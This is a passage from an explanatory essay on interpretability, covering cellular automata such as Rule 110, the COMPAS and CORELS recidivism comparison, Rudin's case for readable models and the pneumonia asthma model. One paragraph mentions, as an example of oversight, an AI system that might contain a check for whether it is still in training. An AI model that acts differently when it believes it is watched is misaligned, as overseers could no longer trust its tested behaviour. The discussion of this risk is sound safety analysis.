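Nobody has found a shortcut like that for Rule 110, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. If a reasonable number of processors working in parallel could make the prediction in time that grows only as a power of log t, then every problem that ordinary computers can solve in reasonable time could be sped up in a similar way. Computer scientists widely believe that no such general speed-up exists, though nobody has proved it.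 The result became possible after Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a way to translate Turing machines into Rule 110 without the exponential slowdown of Cook's original translation.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, goes further and concludes that finding a cell's state requires simulating every step in sequence. Taken literally, this is too strong. A precomputed table with 2¹⁸ (262,144) entries can advance a block of six cells by six steps at once, given the blocks on either side. The theorem only makes a shortcut as drastic as Rule 90's unlikely.

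A person who knows a system's rule may therefore have up to three different things, and arguments about transparency often run them together:

- an *account* of how the behaviour arises, which traces each state back to its causes;
- a *prediction* of the outcome that takes less work than the run itself;
- a *guarantee* that something always or never happens, in every run and however long it lasts.

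Rule 110 can explain the value of any cell after the starting row. Each cell is 0 or 1 because of the three cells above it, and those cells can be explained the same way, back to the start. The prospects for long-range prediction are poor, but the rule table does provide some guarantees. For example, Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so it can occur only in the starting row.

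The table is enough to prove this. Only 111, 100 and 000 give 0, and in each of them the centre cell equals its right-hand neighbour. So if 01010 had just appeared, the cell above each of its three 0s would equal the next cell to the right. The row above would therefore contain three consecutive pairs, each 00 or 11. Each 1 in 01010 would have to come from 001 or 110, so neighbouring pairs would differ, and the six cells would be 001100 or 110011. But both contain 011 above a cell that should be 0, and 011 gives 1, so 01010 cannot arise. This short proof holds for every starting row and every later step, although the rule is irreducible.

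For other rules, people know how the automaton works but still cannot prove a property that looks elementary. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for a proof that the centre column of Rule 30, starting from one black cell, never becomes periodic. The column does not become periodic in the first billion steps, but this does not prove that it never will. An undated page, *Rule 30* on the site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, describes the claim as still unproved after some forty years.

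Predictions can also leave out detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks, assigned each block a single value, and looked for a rule that would correctly predict the blocks' values without using the individual cells. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, looks random. But when its cells are grouped in threes and a block counts as 1 only if all three cells are 1s, the blocks follow Rule 128, a very simple rule in which a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1s. Rule 128 predicts the way long, solid stretches of 1s shrink, but leaves out everything smaller.

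They conclude that an irreducible system may still have a useful theory for people who ask coarser questions. Their evidence is weaker than the figure of 240 suggests. Of the 256 rules, only Rule 110 had been proved irreducible, and the simple rule they found for it only guarantees that 01010 never arises, which few people would call a theory. They failed with sixteen rules, including Rule 30, and could not tell whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper.

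### Weak emergence

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau used irreducibility to define weak emergence. He proposed that a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if someone who knows everything about the parts can derive it only by simulating them. The parts still determine the whole, so weak emergence involves nothing mysterious. The centre column of Rule 30 is a plausible example, but nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for computing it.

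Andy Clark, another philosopher, raised a difficulty that the encyclopedia illustrates with an automaton that nobody designed. Its task is to turn a row of 0s and 1s entirely into whichever digit was more common at the start. This is hard because each cell has access to only a few neighbours, and mathematicians have proved that no rule of this kind can always get it right. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell used a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate rules at random and keeps the better ones, to search for rules that usually succeed. One rule it found, φ17083, fills the picture with white, black and grey regions that expand and shrink until one colour has taken over.

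Crutchfield and Mitchell then applied a mathematical filter that removes the regular regions and leaves only the boundaries between them. Some boundaries keep their shape as they move, like particles. There are five stable types and one unstable type. When particles meet, they destroy each other or turn into other particles according to fixed reactions. For instance, an α and a δ make a µ, which signals that 1s are in the majority in that part of the row. Wim Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell later showed that one can predict the automaton's answer from the particles alone, without running the cells.

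By Bedau's definition, then, the answer is not emergent, although most people would call it a textbook case because no cell contains the computation and nobody wrote it into the rule. One can keep the definition by accepting that verdict, but the example matters more for explanation than the word "emergent" does. A search process produced this rule, its table is unreadable, and its pictures looked like a tangle, yet its mechanism turned out to consist of a few parts and a few reactions. Cook's proof had also relied on such parts, since he reasoned about gliders and hardly ever about single cells.

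### The Kalmykovs' transparent automata

Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024), in *A white box solution to the black box problem of AI*, present cellular automata as the solution to opaque AI. They grade mathematical models by how much control the models give over the interactions of a system's parts. In their scheme, black-box models describe overall behaviour without representing the parts, like an equation that gives a population's total each year but contains no individuals. White-box models build the behaviour up from individual parts that follow discrete, deterministic rules, and grey-box models lie in between. This classification depends on the kind of mathematics involved, whereas the usual test is whether a person can follow the working.

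Their evidence comes from ecology. They started from a program for the Game of Life, John Conway's automaton on a square grid, in which a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. They kept the grid and replaced the rules. Each site is a habitat with room for one individual, which lives for one step. The habitat then takes one step to recover. Individuals never move, but they place offspring in neighbouring sites, so the choice of neighbourhood limits how many offspring each can have. All the species consume the same resources in the same amounts, which makes them complete competitors.

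Ecologists had long held that complete competitors cannot coexist indefinitely, because the one with any advantage will drive out the others. This idea, called the competitive exclusion principle, makes it puzzling that nature contains so many species with similar needs. In the Kalmykovs' automaton, complete competitors did coexist indefinitely under conditions that were supposed to rule it out, so the Kalmykovs reformulated the principle. They also report that the automaton reproduces the S-shaped curve of population growth, and that its populations collapse when resources take longer to recover.

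The coexistence result is a good use of a transparent model. A single clear counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot happen, and anyone can check every birth in the automaton. The result is weaker as an explanation of real biodiversity, because it shows only how competitors could coexist. Whether plants or plankton actually coexist this way depends on how closely they resemble immobile individuals with identical lifespans.

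The Kalmykovs extend this precedent to AI in general. They want to revive symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit concepts by logical rules. They think four obstacles held it back: opaque mathematics, ambiguous words, the lack of a common system of concepts, and the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. Their remedy is a cellular automaton whose rules follow from the axioms of a general theory of the subject. They expect such automata to be reliable, controllable and safe, and they foresee hybrids in which automata control the decisions made by neural networks. They write that their analysis "fully confirmed" the hypothesis, but the working models in the article are all ecological, and none is an AI system that makes decisions about anything else.

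The largest gap is the missing theory. The ecological automaton was possible because its makers could state what an individual is, how long it lives and where its offspring go. Nobody has axioms like these for recognising a face, judging a loan application or answering a question about a poem. The Kalmykovs accept that their programme needs an axiomatic theory of every domain, a system of concepts to join the theories together, and an ethics shared by all people and all AI. They liken the task to David Hilbert's 1900 problem of finding axioms for physics, and they blame two hundred years of positivism for the shortage of people willing to take it on. If some knowledge has no short summary, the theory they need for it does not exist, and no change in scientific culture will produce it.

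The Kalmykovs' answer to the search problem is also doubtful. They point out that an automaton applies its rules everywhere at once, so the time it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the system and the length of the rules. That is true of working out what follows from a given state, but it does not help with choosing between options. They count chess as an ancient white-box model, and its rules are perfectly clear, but they only determine which moves are legal. Someone who has to pick a good move still faces the combinatorial explosion, unless the theory of the domain already contains the answer.

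Transparency does not ensure safety in the way the Kalmykovs suppose. Rule 110 is discrete, deterministic and local, so by their standard it is as transparent as a system can be. Yet no general method can determine whether it will ever reach a certain configuration, and many safety questions take that form. On a finite grid, the automaton must eventually repeat itself, so one could in principle run it until it does, but this can be impractical, since a ring of only a hundred cells has about 10³⁰ possible states. Each decision of the Kalmykovs' automaton can be explained, but anyone who wants a guarantee must prove it separately, which will be easy for some rules and hopeless for others.

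### Wolfram's trained automata

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram studied similar systems and reached the opposite conclusion. He wanted a model of machine learning simple enough to draw completely, so he replaced the neural network with what he calls a rule array. It works like a one-row cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step may follow either of two rules. The pattern of choices serves the same function as a network's weights.

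In one example the two rules were 4 and 146, and the goal was an array in which the pattern grown from a single black cell dies out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram trained the array with a program that repeatedly switched the rule at one randomly chosen position, ran the array, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This reliably worked, and each sequence of random changes ended in a different array. A few solutions were simple, but in most the black cells form an irregular pattern that happens to end at step 50, and Wolfram could find no design in it.

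Wolfram constructed a readable solution that uses the second rule, Rule 146, only once. Under Rule 4, a black cell between two white ones stays black, so it would continue down the array forever, but under Rule 146 it turns white. An engineer would therefore use Rule 4 everywhere except at the point where the cell should die, and use Rule 146 there. Random changes normally lead to a tangled solution instead.

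In a harder task, an array could compute a simple mathematical function after 50,000 random changes, but Wolfram again could not identify a mechanism. He also compared arrays that compute the Rule 30 table from the basic logical operations AND and XOR. The smallest possible arrays look haphazard. One he built step by step from a formula is easy to follow, but it is considerably larger.

Wolfram concludes that training samples from the enormous variety of things that simple programs do and keeps whatever fits the goal, rather than building mechanisms. One can trace every step of the result, but in general there will be no human-level explanation of why it works. He thinks a trade-off is unavoidable, because a system that people can understand must be computationally reducible, and restricting machine learning to such systems would give up much of its power. He allows that every irreducible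 system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where simpler laws hold, but nothing ensures that those laws concern anything people care about.

The rule arrays are a difficult case for the Kalmykovs' programme. They are discrete, deterministic and local, which are all the mathematical properties supposed to make a model transparent, yet people cannot read them. The ecological automaton was readable because its authors had chosen each rule for a reason. The grid and the discrete states only made the automaton easier to check.

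Wolfram's generalisation goes well beyond his examples. He judged the arrays mostly by looking at pictures, and failing to see a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. Rule φ17083 also came out of a random search and looked like a tangle until Crutchfield and Mitchell knew what to filter out. Wolfram did not analyse his arrays in that way. He also did not prove that they are irreducible, and says only that one can expect it. It is unclear how much irreducibility means for an array that runs for 50 steps from one fixed start, since the term concerns how the work of prediction grows as runs get longer.

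The choice of task matters too. An array trained to survive for 50 steps from a single starting cell has nothing to generalise. Any pattern that happens to end at the right moment counts as success, so it is unsurprising that training finds accidental solutions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism concerned networks that do well on data they have never seen, which the survival task does not test. Wolfram came closer to testing this when he ran his function-learning array on inputs unlike those in its training. When the array gave a definite answer, it was usually one of the function's two correct values, but he found no simple description of which inputs led to which value. This result is better evidence for his view than the survival task.

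The method of training also affects the result. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the single change that helped most, he got a solution to the survival task that he calls "mechanical". The same method got stuck on the function-learning task. Real neural networks learn by gradient descent, which is more like this method than like random trial and error, but continuous weights make it much less likely to get stuck. The rule-array experiments don't show what kind of solution gradient descent tends to find.

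Wolfram relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence to extend his lesson from rule arrays to neural networks. The principle holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. The encyclopedia collects several objections to it. Mitchell finds it plausible that her brain and a roundworm's can both support universal computation, but does not accept that the computations they perform are equally sophisticated. Scott Aaronson argues that calling two computations equivalent means little unless translating between them is easier than the problem itself. Otherwise, the translation may be solving the problem. Cook's starting rows show how elaborate a translation can be. Two systems may be able to compute the same things and still differ greatly in how readable they are after training.

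*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, applies irreducibility to neural networks. It argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its environment will probably be irreducible, so that the most efficient way to learn what it will do is to run it in that environment, and detailed study of its internals cannot provide a reliable safety plan. A commenter named Erik agreed that nobody will predict such a system's every action, but denied that this settles the matter. People who know roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works cannot predict its moves, but they can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation inside an AI system that checks whether the system is still in training, and change its output to see whether the behaviour changes. The essay's author remained somewhat pessimistic even about such coarse facts. Erik is right that irreducibility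 limits detailed prediction but may still allow a coarse prediction or a guarantee, such as the absence of 01010 in Rule 110. But we cannot tell from the theory of cellular automata whether the coarse facts that remain predictable in a trained network will be the ones that matter for safety.

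## A short rule list against the COMPAS score

In one Florida county, a list of three rules that a computer learned from public records predicted which defendants would reoffend about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that courts and parole boards use across the United States. For this task, restricting machine learning to systems people can understand has caused no measurable loss of accuracy, though Wolfram expected machine learning to lose much of its power under that restriction.

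COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is risk-assessment software sold by Northpointe, now called equivant. An official fills in a questionnaire from records and the person's own answers, and the software scores several kinds of risk from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) names nine states where judges receive assessments of this type at sentencing.

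*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes what the company discloses. The score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of five terms: the person's age, their age at first arrest, and three subscales covering past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. The weights are secret. The questionnaire collects 137 variables, but equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the other variables assess people's needs. Much of the disagreement is about how to count inputs, since the three subscales in the violence score combine up to 26 answers. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. It is a black box because it is secret, as the lender's ten-line formula is.

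### Question 19

In July 2016, a New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He had spent 26 years in prison for his part, at sixteen, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction and had a job waiting for him. The official who filled in his COMPAS questionnaire had wrongly answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The lawyer Rebecca Wexler describes the case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

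Because the weights were secret, Rodríguez could not look up whether the mistake mattered, so he compared results with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 after an official reassessed him and changed only that answer. The official in Rodríguez's case then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody recalculated the score. Rodríguez went back to the parole board in January 2017 with the same score and won parole anyway.

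If the formula had been published, Rodríguez would not have had to investigate how his score was calculated. But the prison could still have refused to correct an error it had already admitted, and the answer to question 19 would still have depended on an official's opinion. The case is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complicated models. Northpointe has said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reply that the agency is not the person being scored. In 2023 Fordham Law reported that one of its professors, Martha Rayner, had criticised New York's parole board in the *Times Union* newspaper for using COMPAS, also because of the secrecy.

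### The rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS. From the Florida records it learned a model that fits in four lines:

1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new offence within two years.
2. Otherwise, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict a new offence.
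3. Otherwise, for anyone with more than three earlier offences, predict a new offence.
4. For everyone else, predict no new offence.

The first rule does not apply to a woman of 22 with two earlier offences, but the second does, so the model predicts that she will reoffend. If she were 24 with the same record, it would predict that she will not, and that prediction would change only with a fourth offence. She or her lawyer could work this out in a minute. They could also see what the model leaves out, such as how serious the offences were and how long ago they happened.

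### How CORELS proves that no list is better

CORELS starts from 13 yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they are male or aged 18 to 20. It combines these into about 122 possible conditions, each containing at most two facts. A rule list is an ordered choice of conditions, and each rule predicts whatever happened to most of the people it catches. There are about 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

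R = share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty on length. Angelino and colleagues set it to 0.005 and trained on 6,217 records at a time, so an extra rule had to prevent more than 31 errors to be included.

The search builds lists from the top down. It is manageable because later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes, since the first rule that applies to a person decides their classification. The errors and penalties of the opening rules therefore set a minimum R for every list that begins with them. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of the records, which gives R = 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. If two opening rules already misclassify 34%, every list that begins with them has an R of at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35. CORELS can discard all these lists without examining them, including nearly 1.7 million lists of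 five rules.

Other bounds rule out more lists. In an optimal list, each rule must classify at least a share λ of the records correctly. Two openings with the same rules in a different order catch the same people, so the search needs to extend only the more accurate one. When people with identical recorded facts had different outcomes, every list must misclassify some of them, which raises the minimum.

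CORELS searches until it has scored or ruled out every list, which proves that none is better than the one it returns. Older methods such as CART, which build a decision tree one split at a time, don't provide this proof. The proof can take much longer than finding the list. On a set of New York police records, with λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in about 0.008 seconds and needed another 70 seconds to prove that it was the best. The proof applies only to the training records, the available conditions and the chosen λ. A list's performance on new people has to be tested separately.

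### How accurate the two are

ProPublica collected records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 complete records. In 46% of them, the person faced a new charge within two years. The researchers divided the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

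CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part of the data to another, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is better. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and seven other learning methods did not do significantly better than CORELS or COMPAS. CORELS roughly matched COMPAS even when it could use only age and earlier offences.

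The comparison somewhat favours CORELS. It learned from people in the same county and period as those it was tested on, and reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no loses information. When two other researchers matched COMPAS with a two-variable formula in 2018, equivant objected that they had not tested the formula on an outside population. CORELS was not tested on one here either. The company also took the 2018 tie as confirmation that COMPAS works.

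The records also have faults. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing mistake in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns of measurement biases and errors in such data generally. CORELS, unlike COMPAS, could have learned some of these errors. The study supports only the conclusion that, on these records, the secret questionnaire added nothing detectable to age, sex and a count of past offences.

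### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop CORELS, drew a much broader conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should give up post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the black box. It cannot match the black box everywhere, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. If the two agree in 90% of cases, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and she concludes that people can trust neither model.

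This holds for an explanation that tries to copy the whole model, but a partial account can be entirely correct, like Rule 128's account of the long stretches of 1s in Rule 146. Anyone who can run both models can also spot where their predictions differ. Rudin's stronger point is that the models can agree for different reasons, which is much harder to notice. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions of a model that uses only age and record, yet give a false account of how the model reached them.

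Rudin thinks this happened to ProPublica. Its reporters fitted a formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that race affected the scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. They assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, as the company's documentation implies.

Rudin, Wang and Coker checked that assumption by plotting raw scores for general reoffending against age. They reasoned that the lowest score at each age should belong to people with no criminal history and nothing else to raise their risk, so it should show the effect of age alone. If the documentation were right, those lowest scores would lie on a straight line, but they fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. After the researchers subtracted this curve, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. They lacked many of the questionnaire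 answers and could not check their reconstruction against the real formula. Northpointe replied that its guide gave only an informal description, and Rudin and colleagues objected that the description was an equation.

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog yields almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

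People put up with all this because they believe black boxes are more accurate. Rudin says it is a myth that interpretability requires sacrificing accuracy, at least when the variables in the data are already meaningful. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained far more by interpreting results, finding faults in the data and trying again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize.

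Rudin also raises practical problems with COMPAS. It ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who does not know this cannot adjust for it. Long questionnaires also lead to more mistakes. If officials get 1% of answers wrong, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain an error. The risk to any one score is lower. It would be 23% for the violence score, which uses 26 answers, and 3% for the rule list, which uses three facts.

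Rudin therefore suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she allowed that one might exist. Experiments with people are still needed to show whether judges and doctors decide better with a model they can read.

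### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a mathematical reason to expect ties like the one in Florida elsewhere. If very many models have an error within a small margin of the best on a given body of data, some of them are probably simple. The collection of all models within that margin is called the Rashomon set. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin and two colleagues developed the theory in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019).

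*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some small distance δ of it. If complex models are at least 2δ apart, the balls of radius δ around them do not overlap. Each ball that lies wholly inside the Rashomon set therefore contains a different simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as the number of such balls that fit inside it. Similarly, if everywhere in a country is within a kilometre of a well, a district with room for four separate circles of that radius must have at least four wells.

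The argument depends mostly on this assumption. It is plausible for a table of ages and offences, where short rules can come close to most sensible models. But nobody has shown that a short rule list lies close to every good network for recognising faces.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running many different algorithms on the data as a quick, informal check of whether the Rashomon set is large. Similar results suggest that it is, and the results on the Florida data are clearly similar.

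Equally accurate models in a large set can also disagree about individuals. The lists that Angelino and colleagues tested differed slightly from the one they printed first. In seven of the ten rounds, the typical list applied its rule about two or three earlier offences only to people aged 21 and 22. In the other three, a further rule covered ages 23 to 25. A 23-year-old man with two earlier offences would therefore get a different prediction depending on which list the court adopted.

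Additive models raise the same problem. They add up a separate contribution from each variable, which can be drawn as a curve. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that such models can be equally accurate even when their curves look quite different. Rudin considers this variety an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But a readable model then explains only its own predictions, and somebody has to justify choosing it over other equally accurate ones.

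### Noisy data and newer methods

Reoffending may be an unusually favourable case for simple models. Much of what decides whether someone commits another crime is never recorded, and few of the recorded facts help predict it. Every method may soon reach the same low limit on accuracy, in which case the tie is better evidence about the data than about interpretability. Angelino and colleagues themselves say that justice data do not support highly accurate predictions.

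Rudin accepts the premise and argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that noise produces large Rashomon sets. Noisy data lead analysts to use simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. She expects the trade-off to disappear wherever there is enough noise and simple models can approximate complex ones, but concedes that problems without noise may be different. Her claim is therefore much narrower than a general denial of the trade-off, though it still covers many decisions about people.

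The black boxes of 2018 are also no longer the strongest. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data (data in rows and columns) by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Tuned combinations of neural networks or of decision trees ranked highest. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a newer kind of system, a large network trained in advance that takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the labels of the other rows. Its strongest version beat every method outside its family by over 200 Elo points on TabArena's 51 datasets. A 200-point lead means winning about three in four comparisons, but it does not measure how large the differences in accuracy are.

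*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) does measure the gap in accuracy. It rebuilt a similar network so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes, and a reader can see the weight given to every earlier case. Across 55 datasets, the rebuilt version was right 82.87% of the time, against 83.33% for the best form of the original, or one extra mistake in about 217 cases. However, the rebuilt version is not a white-box model by the standard of the Florida rule list, because a neural network still decides which earlier cases count as similar. A reader can see which cases a prediction relies on, but not why the network treats them as similar.

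In other comparisons, the results depend heavily on the dataset. *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched the black boxes on some tabular datasets and fell slightly behind on others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks, especially on small datasets, but lose accuracy when outcomes depend on combinations of many variables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties were little help in predicting which method would do best on it. Methods that search for very short models also took much longer to train.

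These results support Rudin more than the leaderboard alone would suggest, because the measured gaps are mostly small. But some of the models closest to the top are much harder to read than three rules about age and past offences. Her weaker proposal fits this evidence well because it would make developers measure the gap for each new problem.

### A readable rule can be unfair

Both COMPAS and the CORELS lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The CORELS lists did not use race, even when it was made available by Angelino and colleagues, who suggest that the difference arises because Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (an average of 4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. If police arrest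 one group more readily than another, a rule that counts past offences will carry that difference into its predictions, even if the rule is clearly written.

A score can also be unfair because of what it leaves out. ProPublica reports that a Louisiana law hands much of the parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER, which relies on factors prisoners cannot change and does not count their efforts to rehabilitate themselves. Publishing every detail of such a score would not help a prisoner improve it.

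Rudin and her colleagues argue that people can criticise a model they can see, and that a person whose liberty is at stake is entitled to a reason they can check. They do not claim that transparency makes a model fair. They do not recommend using the CORELS list, and they say that no decision should depend only on age and criminal history. They answer those who would abolish risk scores by arguing that judges deciding without data are also black boxes, and are more biased and less consistent.

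### Images and language

The rule list works because age and earlier offences already mean something before training. A short rule about pixels would be useless, since a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin replies that each field needs its own idea of interpretability. Experts identify birds by pointing to the head or throat and saying what it resembles, so her colleagues built a network that works similarly. In training, it selects parts of pictures as prototypes, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with each species' prototypes and adds up the similarities to classify the bird. These similarities are the actual basis of the decision, and the network was about as accurate as the black boxes it was adapted from.

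This improves on a saliency map, but only the last step is readable. The earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are an ordinary neural network with unreadable weights. Rudin's paper offers no comparable design for a system that writes text, which has no fixed list of answers to compare with prototypes.

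## The pneumonia model and what transparency does for trust

The Florida rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Readable models can also let people find mistakes that accuracy tests miss. In the 1990s, researchers based mainly in Pittsburgh trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could save a lot of money by treating low-risk patients at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the average cost of hospital care at 18 to 28 times the cost of care outside hospital. But one of the readable models had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, when asthma actually makes pneumonia much more dangerous.

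### How asthma came to look protective

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. One of the eight was a set of if-then rules. A typical rule predicted low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level.

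Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, returned to it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports that the rule-learning program also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule matched the records, because hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models had data on asthma but not on intensive care, so they associated the lower risk with asthma. If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home based on a model's predictions, those patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

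The researchers already knew about this kind of weakness in their data, which covered only patients admitted to hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that any model trained on these data assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. That assumption is wrong for asthmatic patients.

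Testing the models on more of the same records could not expose the problem, because the test patients had been in hospital too. With one setting, the rules that Ambrosino and colleagues tested put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. That death rate of 1% met the doctors' target, but it does not show how many would have died if they had been sent home.

### Why the team rejected the neural network

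The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too. The team knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining a network without asthmatic patients or without the asthma variable. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy is protective. Even the roughly 600 weights of the network in the 1997 study were too many to interpret by reading them.

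The team instead chose logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results to get a risk score. This model also linked asthma to lower risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

How much accuracy the team gave up depends on the data. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a second, smaller dataset, which included people treated at home, a neural network scored 0.86, well above logistic regression's 0.77. On the hospital records, the network led by only about 0.02. The 1997 study also compared the share of patients predicted to survive who in fact died, and all eight models were within one percentage point of one another.

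### Adding up a patient's risk

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a type of model that did not require this sacrifice. A generalized additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that converts it into a contribution to the risk score. E[y] is the model's prediction, here the probability p of death. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that contributions can be added without the probability going below 0 or above 1. Adding one point to the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

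The training program fits each curve to the data with many small decision trees, then shifts it so that it averages zero over the training patients. The constant β₀ then represents a baseline risk. Some facts matter in combination, so Caruana and colleagues added terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of facts, which a reader can view as heat maps. Their pneumonia model has 46 terms for single facts and 10 for pairs.

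The table below is for an invented patient, a 40-year-old with asthma and otherwise mild symptoms. The baseline and the contribution of age come from Caruana and colleagues, and the other numbers are made up. The last two columns show what happens if a doctor removes the asthma term or redraws it so that asthma raises the risk.

| Contribution | As learned | Asthma removed | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
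| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 40 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Normal pulse, breathing and temperature | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Normal blood tests | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| All other terms | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Total score | −4.67 | −4.37 | −4.07 |
| Probability of death | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the total back into a probability. If a hospital sent home everyone whose risk was below 1%, it would send this patient home under the original model and admit them under either edited version.

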